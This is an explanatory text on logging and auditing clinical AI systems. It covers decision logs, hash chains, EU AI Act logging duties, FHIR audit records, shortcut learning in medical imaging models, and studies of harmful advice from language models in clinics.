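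The inputs are easy to get wrong because hospital records keep changing. Suppose a doctor ordered antibiotics by phone at 2:30 a.m. and entered the order at 3:20, giving 2:30 as the time. The record now suggests that a model run at 3 a.m. could have used the order, but the order was not yet in the system. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for supervising AI that arranges care such as nursing home transfers. The design takes a digital fingerprint of the inputs before the AI proposes anything. The fingerprint can prove that a saved copy of the inputs is unaltered, but it can't recreate a missing copy, so the hospital needs to keep both the fingerprint and the copy.

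The log also needs the time of each measurement. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) proposes a logging standard called MedLog and describes its use at four sites, including an intensive care unit in Bern where a model predicted circulatory failure. Among patients whose circulation failed within eight hours, the average predicted risk was 0.18 if their last lactate test was under two hours old, but 0.01 if it was more than 22 hours old. The model had partly learned to treat a lack of recent tests as a sign that doctors weren't worried. An investigator who had only the lactate value, and not its time, would probably miss this.

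The software should save the chart it displayed rather than rely on someone recalculating it later, because SHAP can produce a different chart when it samples a different set of background patients. The software should also record which screen the nurse opened, because if her phone showed only "Sepsis alert", she never saw the chart. Even a complete entry identifies an account rather than a person, because on a busy night a nurse may use a computer where a colleague is still logged in.

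The investigator can use the inputs and both versions to rerun the sepsis model. A result of 40% would support the log, while 31% would mean that an entry is wrong or that something missing from the log affected the score.

MedLog creates one record each time software calls a model. The record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model, the user, the patient or other subject, the inputs, internal details such as attribution scores, the output, later outcomes, and user feedback. The software sends the first part when the call starts, so a record exists even if the model crashes. No field is specifically for the alert threshold, so a hospital would have to decide where to record it.

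Hospitals can add some of this logging to an existing product. Noori and colleagues suggest placing a program between the record system and the model to copy the data passing between them. That program would not capture what the nurse's screen displayed or which button she pressed, so the screen's developer has to build that in. Logging added after this alert could help with the next investigation, but it would not recover the details missing from this one.

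### What a language model adds

Suppose a language model also reads the patient's notes and writes a short summary to accompany the alert. The log then needs several more items:

- the full prompt, including the vendor's standing instructions, which users may never see
- the text of each retrieved passage, because the hospital may since have updated the guideline it came from
- each tool call, such as a search for recent blood results, and what it returned
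- the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words
- the supplier's exact model version, because a general product name can refer to a different model a month later
- the complete summary, and any changes the nurse or doctor made to it

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical health system that uses an AI assistant to draft visit notes and follow-up plans. Months later, its safety office finds that follow-up of abnormal results was often late. To find out whether the assistant contributed, reviewers need to know which version and prompt template produced each note and how often doctors accepted the draft almost unchanged. In many organisations, they would have to piece this together from vendor documents, configuration settings and emails.

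Even with all these items, a rerun may give a different answer, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Setting the randomness to zero doesn't always prevent this. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the total can depend on the order of the additions, which can change with the number of other requests the supplier is processing. If two words are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word depends on that choice. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old model, which makes an exact rerun impossible.

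A San Diego health system used a language model to extract information from patient records for sepsis quality reports. The system asked the model the same question about the same patient several times and took the majority answer. Noori and colleagues found that, on average, 95.4% of pairs of these repeated answers agreed. Agreement was higher for simple facts, such as whether the patient had refused treatment (98.9%), than for whether the patient had severe sepsis (88.4%).

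The investigator therefore needs the original summary and can't substitute a new one. Reruns can still show whether the original was typical. If 19 out of 20 new summaries mentioned the high lactate and the original did not, the nurse probably received an unusually poor summary.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

A log is weaker evidence if someone could have edited it without leaving a trace. A hash chain makes many edits detectable. It uses a hash function, such as SHA-256, which turns any text into a fixed-length fingerprint called a hash. Changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to write a second text with the same hash.

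Each record's hash covers its own content and the hash of the record before it:

hashₙ = H(hashₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and n is the record's position in the chain. Three records from the night of the alert might look like this, with hashes shortened to four characters:

| Record | Content | Previous hash | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 03:00, score 40%, alert sent | none | 7c1e |
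| 2 | 03:04, nurse opened alert | 7c1e | a92b |
| 3 | 03:06, nurse called doctor | a92b | 05fd |

Suppose someone changes 03:04 to 03:40 in record 2, so that the nurse appears to have been slow. The hash of the new text might be e618, which doesn't match the stored a92b. If the person replaces a92b with e618, record 2 looks correct, but record 3 still contains a92b as its previous hash. To hide the change, the person has to recalculate record 3 and every record after it.

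Someone with full control of the log can easily recalculate the hashes. Wu and colleagues checked a chain of 100,000 records in about two-thirds of a second, and rewriting one should not take much longer. The chain is therefore much stronger if someone outside the hospital's computer department holds a copy of the latest hash. If an outside body had received the hash 05fd that morning, it could detect the change because a rewritten chain would end in a different hash. Wu and colleagues require such an outside witness, storage that can't be overwritten, and a read-only copy for the people who oversee the system.

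An outside copy also helps detect deletions from the end of the log. If someone removes the last of three records, the first two still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes software that controls what an AI assistant can see on a shared screen, acknowledges that its check accepts a shortened or even empty log.

A hash chain takes very little computing time. In Wu and colleagues' tests, adding a record took less than 0.04 milliseconds. *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) reports tens of microseconds per event for a similar tool, which detected every edit, insertion, deletion and reordering in 2,000 trials. This detection rate follows from how hash chains work, and it applies to logs that had already been sealed.

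A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If the sepsis model scores every patient every 15 minutes and there is no record for 3:15, the investigator can notice the gap and ask why. But if the nurse asked a colleague for advice in the corridor, or a doctor consulted a chatbot on a personal phone, the log would show no gap. A chain also preserves entries that were wrong when they were recorded. If the laboratory mixed up two blood samples, the log would contain the wrong patient's lactate and every hash would still match.

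### The AI Act and ISO/IEC 24970

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. For AI in medical devices, this duty starts in August 2028. The logs must help identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and let the developer and the hospital monitor it in use. The article lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The developer of a sepsis model must therefore work out which events to log to serve the article's purposes, and could perhaps comply without saving the chart the nurse saw.

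*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that for high-risk work shared between people and AI, a log of inputs, outputs and versions is not enough to comply. Many serious failures come from confusion over who is responsible for what. In the ward example, the nurse might have closed the alert because she assumed the doctor had received it too. A log of only her click would not show this, but one that also recorded who else received the alert would at least suggest it. Article 12 does not mention such information, so the paper's claim is an interpretation.

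Article 12 does not require logs to be tamper-proof either. An investigator can often check an ordinary log against phone records, laboratory systems and staff accounts. But if the hospital and the vendor blame each other, a log that either of them could have edited will do little to resolve the dispute. Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* (2026), whose author is developing a tool that signs and chains log entries, goes too far in arguing that a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it undetected.

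Article 19 requires developers to keep the logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets a similar minimum for organisations that use the system, such as hospitals. A hospital that kept logs for only six months could delete the record of an alert before anyone investigated it. It would also have trouble showing that six months suited a sepsis model, since complaints and legal claims about care often take longer than that to appear.

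A technical standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is meant to add detail. In June, Smith reported in *Two standards, one architecture* (2026) that it had reached its final draft but was not finished. The German standards body's web entry, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging* (DIN, 2026), still lists it as a project, with only the 2025 draft on sale. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, refers to ISO/IEC 24970 and is at an earlier stage. Developers who follow the European standard could eventually be legally presumed to comply with Article 12.

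CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft, *Artificial intelligence – AI system logging*, describes a log entry as a combination of parts, such as a time, a source, an event type, the data and a severity level. For a sepsis alert at 3 a.m., these might be "03:00", "sepsis model 2.3", "prediction", the inputs with the 40% score, and "high". An annex gives an optional sample information model for structuring this data.

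Developers choose which events to log based on risk. In the technical documentation, they must explain these choices, how accurate the recorded times are, and what happens when the log runs out of space. The investigator needs accurate times because, if the alert server's clock ran five minutes fast, a nurse who opened an alert after two minutes would appear to have opened it three minutes before it was sent.

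VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German engineering association, suggests that much of the information developers should record under the draft concerns errors, such as error codes, failed operations and attempts to recover. These records would help if the sepsis software crashed. But the model can give a septic patient a score of 5% without producing an error code, so the developer also needs to log ordinary predictions.

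### Recording access and origin in the health record

Hospitals already record who opens a patient's file. FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health records, has a format for this called AuditEvent. In an example from the Uzbekistan Digital Health Platform, a clinician searches for a patient's diagnosis, and the AuditEvent records the action, its purpose, the patient, the item found, the time of the search, and the time the system recorded it. A second FHIR format, Provenance, describes where a piece of data came from and what influenced it.

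On the ward, a Provenance record could link the 40% score to the lactate result, the heart rate and the version of the model that produced it. This would help the investigator explain why the alert fired. The investigator also needs an AuditEvent, which could show that the nurse's account opened the score at 03:04. Developers would still have to make sure the system saves the threshold and the displayed chart.

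HL7, the organisation behind FHIR, says that servers generally would not let users change or delete AuditEvents. But someone with direct access to the database could bypass this restriction, so a hash chain would still be useful.

HL7 is also developing *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide for marking health data that AI has created or influenced. HL7 balloted it in 2026 as a standard for trial use. One of the guide's labels, AIAST, stands for "Artificial Intelligence Asserted". If the language model's summary carried this label, a doctor who read it months later would know it came from software. HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026), a July draft, adapts AuditEvent to record each run of an AI system in Europe.

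### Storage, privacy and staff surveillance

Records are cheap to store for a model that takes only a few numbers as input. If a 500-bed hospital scores every patient every 15 minutes and each record takes two kilobytes, it stores 48,000 records, or 96 megabytes, a day. That adds up to about 35 gigabytes a year, which fits on a cheap memory stick. But Noori and colleagues estimate that logging all the AI in a hospital takes gigabytes to terabytes a day, because scans and long prompts are large and an AI agent may call several models to answer one question.

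Storing a pointer to the data instead of a copy saves space. The Bern team stored pointers for its 223,840 records, which came from only 212 patients. A pointer is safe only if the database keeps old values. If a laboratory corrects a lactate result and the database overwrites the original, an investigator who follows the pointer will find a number that the model never received.

Another way is to keep full details only for cases that look risky. Noori and colleagues warn that this skews the log towards cases that someone already recognised as unusual. If a sepsis model gives a septic patient a score of 5%, it triggers no alert and the case looks low-risk, so the hospital might keep no details of one of the model's most serious mistakes. It would be safer to store the inputs, score and versions for every prediction, and to save space on bulky items such as heatmaps.

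Logs also create another copy of sensitive patient data for the hospital to protect. Encryption helps, but *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) notes that a record's size can still reveal something about its contents, since a large record may contain a scan or a long clinical note. Deleting old data would normally break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) avoids this by calculating each hash from a fingerprint of the patient data instead of the encrypted data, so a hospital can erase the data and still verify the chain. Once the data is erased, an investigator can confirm that an alert occurred but can't reconstruct why.

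Managers could also use a log of what nurses saw to monitor them. They could rank staff by how quickly they open alerts or how often they dismiss them, but these figures are easy to misread. At the MedLog site in Vietnam, where a model monitored patients with tetanus, the system classed each alert as "handled" or "ignored". Clinicians ignored alerts more often in the most severely ill patients. Noori and colleagues suggest that the clinicians may have been tired of alerts, unsure what they meant, or already aware that the patient was getting worse. Ignoring an alert was reasonable if the clinician already knew what it was warning about.

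Staff who know that managers track their response times may start opening alerts quickly without reading them, which would make the log less useful to an investigator. Noori and colleagues recommend strict rules on access to the records and a strong role for clinicians in deciding how the hospital uses them. A hospital could also replace staff names with codes in routine reports and reveal a name only for a formal investigation.

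Patients may want access too. The current AuditEvent standard is mainly for security and privacy staff, but a ballot draft of the next FHIR version would let patients see who had used their records, with some details hidden for privacy. The ward patient or her family could then see that a nurse had opened the alert at 03:04, and the hospital would have to decide whether to show them the nurse's name.

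## Auditing a clinical AI system

An auditor can use the development documents and a decision log to check whether the ward's sepsis model works as its developers intended. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) sets out a procedure for companies to audit their own AI before launch, based on practice in aviation, medical devices and finance. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts it for healthcare. This version also suits hospitals, which can change how staff use a vendor's model even though they can't change the model itself.

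### From scope to follow-up

Both procedures consist of scoping, mapping, collecting evidence, testing and reflection. The reflection stage produces a report and a plan for follow-up. An audit of the ward's model might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Stage | What the auditor does | The ward's sepsis model |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | States the system's purpose, its patients and the benefit it should bring | Alerts should reach staff before they suspect sepsis, in adults on general wards |
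| Map of possible failures | Lists what could go wrong and ranks the risks | An alert may only reflect a colleague's antibiotic order |
| Evidence | Gathers documents, data, earlier test results and access to the model | Test reports, a year of logged scores and inputs, patients' outcomes, a working copy of the model |
| Tests | Looks for patterns in the errors and tries to make the model fail | Of 400 alerts for patients with sepsis, 120 followed an antibiotic order. Without the order, 90 of those 120 scores fall below the threshold |
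| Report | Sets out the findings and the remaining risks | Almost a quarter of the correct alerts depended on a colleague's suspicion |
| Follow-up | Agrees on changes and a date for the next audit | The developer retrains the model without antibiotic orders, and the hospital repeats the tests |

An ordinary accuracy test would count those 90 alerts as successes, because the patients did have sepsis. To find the fault, the auditor has to ask what the alerts are for. Liu and colleagues count a correct output as an error if the model clearly reached it by a flawed process, because the model is likely to make mistakes later.

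Auditors map possible failures using failure modes and effects analysis, an engineering method in which a team goes through a process step by step and asks what could go wrong. Liu and colleagues illustrate it with an audit of a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The auditor scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill a patient, and a frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day. These scores help auditors decide what to test first, but Liu and colleagues warn against treating them as a measure of safety.

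The documents an auditor needs may be scattered across teams or may not exist. Raji and colleagues suggest that the auditor can then write them or require the product team to do so. Documents written at this stage are weaker evidence than those written before the tests.

Testing often starts with the model's known mistakes. The hip fracture auditor noticed that many involved abnormal bones or joints, such as those deformed by Paget's disease. After labelling every such hip in the data, the auditor found that the model was wrong on 50% of these hips, compared with 2.5% of all cases.

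Auditors also compare results between groups of patients. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes how a Californian health system checked its own model for predicting emergency visits and unplanned hospital admissions. It compared predicted with actual events by race and ethnicity, gender and neighbourhood. Such comparisons can produce false alarms, especially in small groups. At the usual 5% significance level, if an auditor tests 20 groups in which the model works equally well, on average one will seem different by chance. Liu and colleagues therefore advise confirming any suspicious result in a larger sample.

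After the tests, the developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. The hospital can require a human check, stop using the model for some patients, or withdraw it. Excluding patients with deformed hips would avoid many errors, but Liu and colleagues warn that exclusions can leave some groups with worse care. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital immediately stops using the system.

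### Models that recognised the hospital or the treatment

A model can learn a shortcut, a clue that accompanies a disease in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-known example, in which a network was trained on X-rays from two American institutions. About a third of the images from one showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from the other, so recognising the institution was a good way to guess the diagnosis.

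A network trained to identify which institution an X-ray came from was right for more than 99.9% of images. Heatmaps suggested that it relied partly on the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray to show left or right. A network trained to detect pneumonia had an area under the curve of 0.931 on new images from the two institutions that supplied its training images, but 0.815 on images from a third.

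Liu and colleagues describe tests by DeGrave and colleagues in which side markers again misled a model, this time for COVID-19, as did the position of the patient's shoulders. *Impact of lung segmentation on the diagnosis and explanation of COVID-19* (2020) reports that the investigation used explanation methods and computer-generated images, and found that many high-scoring systems relied on shortcuts.

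A shortcut can also come from treatment. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on later X-rays. Liu and colleagues cite a model for detecting collapsed lungs whose area under the curve was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 for images with drains and 0.77 for those without. The model was therefore less reliable for untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) also found that performance fell on two public X-ray collections when the researchers excluded images with drains.

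DeGrave and colleagues later audited five skin-cancer classifiers in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians*. They used a generative model to alter photographs until a classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists described what had changed. Some changes were to the lesion's pigment pattern, which dermatologists also use. Others were to the texture of the surrounding skin or the colour balance of the photograph, which should not affect the diagnosis.

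Explanations may be more useful to auditors than to a clinician looking at a single case. A doctor may ignore a bright corner in one heatmap, but an auditor can look at hundreds of heatmaps and notice that the bright spot keeps falling on a marker in the image. The auditor can then cover the marker in every image and rerun the model. If the scores barely change, the heatmaps were probably misleading.

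Later results support this caution. In the 2026 tests of the ICON method, older concept-based methods wrongly identified a lens artifact as an influence on the skin-cancer model, which could not have learned to rely on it. Generated images can also mislead. The program that generates them may change several features at once, and the dermatologist may notice one change while the classifier responds to another.

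Some checks need no explanation method. Liu and colleagues plotted the main differences between brain scans from four sites and found that the scans grouped by site. A model trained on them could easily learn to recognise the site, particularly if one hospital contributed most of the patients with the disease. Standardising the images before training reduced the differences.

### What stored records showed in Kenya

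*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki et al., 2026) reviews the advice that GPT-4o gave to staff at 16 Kenyan clinics. Penda Health, the company that runs the clinics, employs mainly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. Staff could press a button in the record system to send their notes, without the patient's identity, to the model and receive comments on the diagnosis, tests and treatment.

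A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 and found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), most often an unsuitable drug. In 67 of the 115, the clinician's final notes fully or partly reflected this advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed as a result. In 118 visits, the model helped clinicians remove or reduce a risk in their original notes.

The finding depended on what the clinics had stored. The researchers had the clinician's notes from before and after the consultation, and the full text of the model's input and output. They needed the output to know what the model had recommended and the earlier notes to identify what the clinician changed. Penda's quality team could check for harm using patients' follow-up records and incident reports.

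These records still could not show what the clinician was thinking. They might have decided on a change before pressing the button but not yet written it down.

Agweyu and colleagues calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. When the researchers rechecked the 37 most serious cases, many turned out to be judgement calls. Most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment that the clinician had already written down. Such advice would appear in the final notes even if the clinician ignored it, whereas beneficial advice often required the clinician to change something. The difference in rates therefore does not necessarily mean that clinicians found harmful advice more convincing.

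The ratings are also somewhat uncertain, because only a tenth of the visits had a second reviewer and one reviewer gave ten of the 37 most serious ratings.

### Rating every decision on the way to a diagnosis

An AI system could advise against antibiotics on the ward patient's first day and then correctly diagnose her sepsis on the third. It would pass a test that checks only the final diagnosis. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClinTraj, an audit designed to find such cases.

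ClinTraj replays a patient's record in stages. At each stage, the AI system receives only the evidence available by then and recommends tests, treatments and next steps, such as discharge. It never receives the treating doctors' thoughts or plans. Raters who know the patient's final diagnosis then score each decision from 0 to 3 for potential harm, and separately for whether it was clinically acceptable. They are instructed not to penalise a system for missing a diagnosis that the evidence did not yet support.

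The researchers tested seven systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two medical models, on admissions to a Chinese hospital. They tested four of these systems on the other cases. The table shows how often a system reached an acceptable final diagnosis after making at least one bad decision.

| Cases | Potentially harmful decision on the way | Clinically unacceptable decision on the way |
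|---|---|---|
| 96 cardiology admissions in China | 55.2% | 24.8% |
| 96 cardiology admissions in the US (MIMIC-IV) | 76.2% | 51.0% |
| 108 written cases from several specialties (ASCENT) | 39.6% | 24.3% |

GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable diagnosis in 91.6% of the Chinese cases, but 35.2% of the routes to those diagnoses included a potentially harmful decision. The most common failure across systems was leaving out an urgent action.

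These percentages depend partly on how many decisions each case involved. If each decision had a 25% chance of being potentially harmful, 68% of patients with four decisions would have at least one that was. No patient was treated on the systems' advice, so "potentially harmful" describes what could have happened if staff had followed it. Without the same ratings for the doctors who treated these patients, it is hard to know whether the systems were more dangerous than ordinary care.

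To test whether feedback helped, Chen and colleagues also took 150 cases up to the system's first serious error and let it continue after different kinds of feedback. The system fixed the error 24.8% of the time when the feedback was only a rejection and a request to reconsider, and 73.6% of the time when the feedback included an explanation of the problem, the correct action and the reason. A button that lets a clinician reject an output may therefore do little to improve the system's next recommendation.

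But a new, unrelated and potentially harmful problem appeared within the next two stages in 30.2% of cases after the detailed correction, compared with 19.7% after the simple rejection. Only 39.6% of the detailed corrections fixed the error and led to a defensible decision with no new danger. One possible reason is that systems kept relying on a correction after new test results had made it out of date.

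A language model rated every decision, and clinicians rated a sample of 300 complete routes so that the researchers could correct the model's ratings. The model judged 50% of decisions potentially harmful, while the clinicians judged only 23.5% to be. Clinicians also disagreed with each other. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors for harm in a pilot study, their agreement score was 0.16, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A hospital that uses such an audit should therefore state who set the standard for harm and not rely on a language model alone to apply it.

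### Who should do the audit

Developers know their system best and can inspect its code and training data, but they have a reason to find it safe. Raji and colleagues propose that a company's own staff audit its systems. They acknowledge that these auditors share the company's interests, and they see internal audits as only one part of a wider system of checks.

A hospital can test the model on its own patients and see how staff use it. But the hospital may lack people with the right mix of clinical and technical skills, and managers who chose an expensive product may not welcome bad news about it. Outside auditors are less affected by a bad result, but they usually have the least access to the system.

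The Kenyan review combined inside and outside auditors. Researchers from outside Penda co-wrote it, but the company recruited the reviewing physicians, and its own staff checked whether patients had been harmed. This made the review somewhat less independent but gave the researchers access to records that an outsider might never have obtained. Liu and colleagues also want developers and hospitals to audit jointly, though they leave open who should lead.

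Liu and colleagues argue that auditors get most of the benefit of full access to a model if they can run new cases and see the outputs. That access is enough for tests such as covering a marker on an X-ray, removing an antibiotic order or comparing groups of patients. LIME and some versions of SHAP also need only the model's outputs, while Grad-CAM and concept vectors need its internal values. A hospital could therefore make the right to run test cases a condition of buying a system.

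Rules that protect patient data can also limit an audit. The terms for MIMIC-IV, a research database of American hospital records, did not allow its text to be sent to public AI services, so Chen and colleagues could not run GPT-5.6 Sol or DeepSeek-V4-Pro on those records. They point out that the systems hospitals are most likely to buy are the hardest to test on such data.

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) warns that the term "AI audit" is so poorly defined that a claim to have passed one is hard to verify. When a vendor makes this claim, a hospital should ask who did the audit, which version of the system they tested, which patients they tested it on, and what access they had.

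Outside organizations are also starting to check how hospitals use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a review of governance frameworks, describes one that combines a health system's own evaluation with third-party assurance reviews. In June 2026, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, launched a certification for responsible use of AI, according to HIT Consultant. Its standards cover governance, data management, bias, safety monitoring and transparency. They mostly concern how a hospital manages AI, so certification would not prove that a particular sepsis model works.

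### How many hospitals test their models

An analysis of a 2023 survey found that 61% of US hospitals with predictive models had tested the models' accuracy on their own patients, and 44% had tested for bias, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. Testing was more common in hospitals that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system, or had built their own models. Patients at poorer hospitals may therefore be more exposed to models that work poorly for them.

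Testing seems to be increasing. In 2023, according to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, 63% of hospitals tested all or most of their models for accuracy and 45% did so for bias. A year later, the figures were 71% and 57%. But in the 2024 survey, published by ONC, 21% of hospitals using predictive AI did not know whether anyone had tested it for bias. Three-quarters said more than one group was responsible for evaluating models, which may bring in more expertise but can also make it unclear who must act on a bad result.

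Hospitals also have more to test. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) found that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. Of those hospitals, 85% used tools from companies other than their record system's supplier.

In an August 2026 survey by KLAS Research and UPMC, a Pennsylvania health system, 92% of health systems said they tested other companies' AI tools before using them. The survey covered only 25 executives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, and testing ranged from formal test cases to limited pilots. Only 44% had a dedicated testing platform or environment, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UPMC, KLAS Research study examines AI adoption trends, governance barriers*.

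A hospital may learn very little about a sepsis model from a small pilot. In a pilot of the ward's model with 100 patients, about ten would develop sepsis. If the model caught seven of them, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%.
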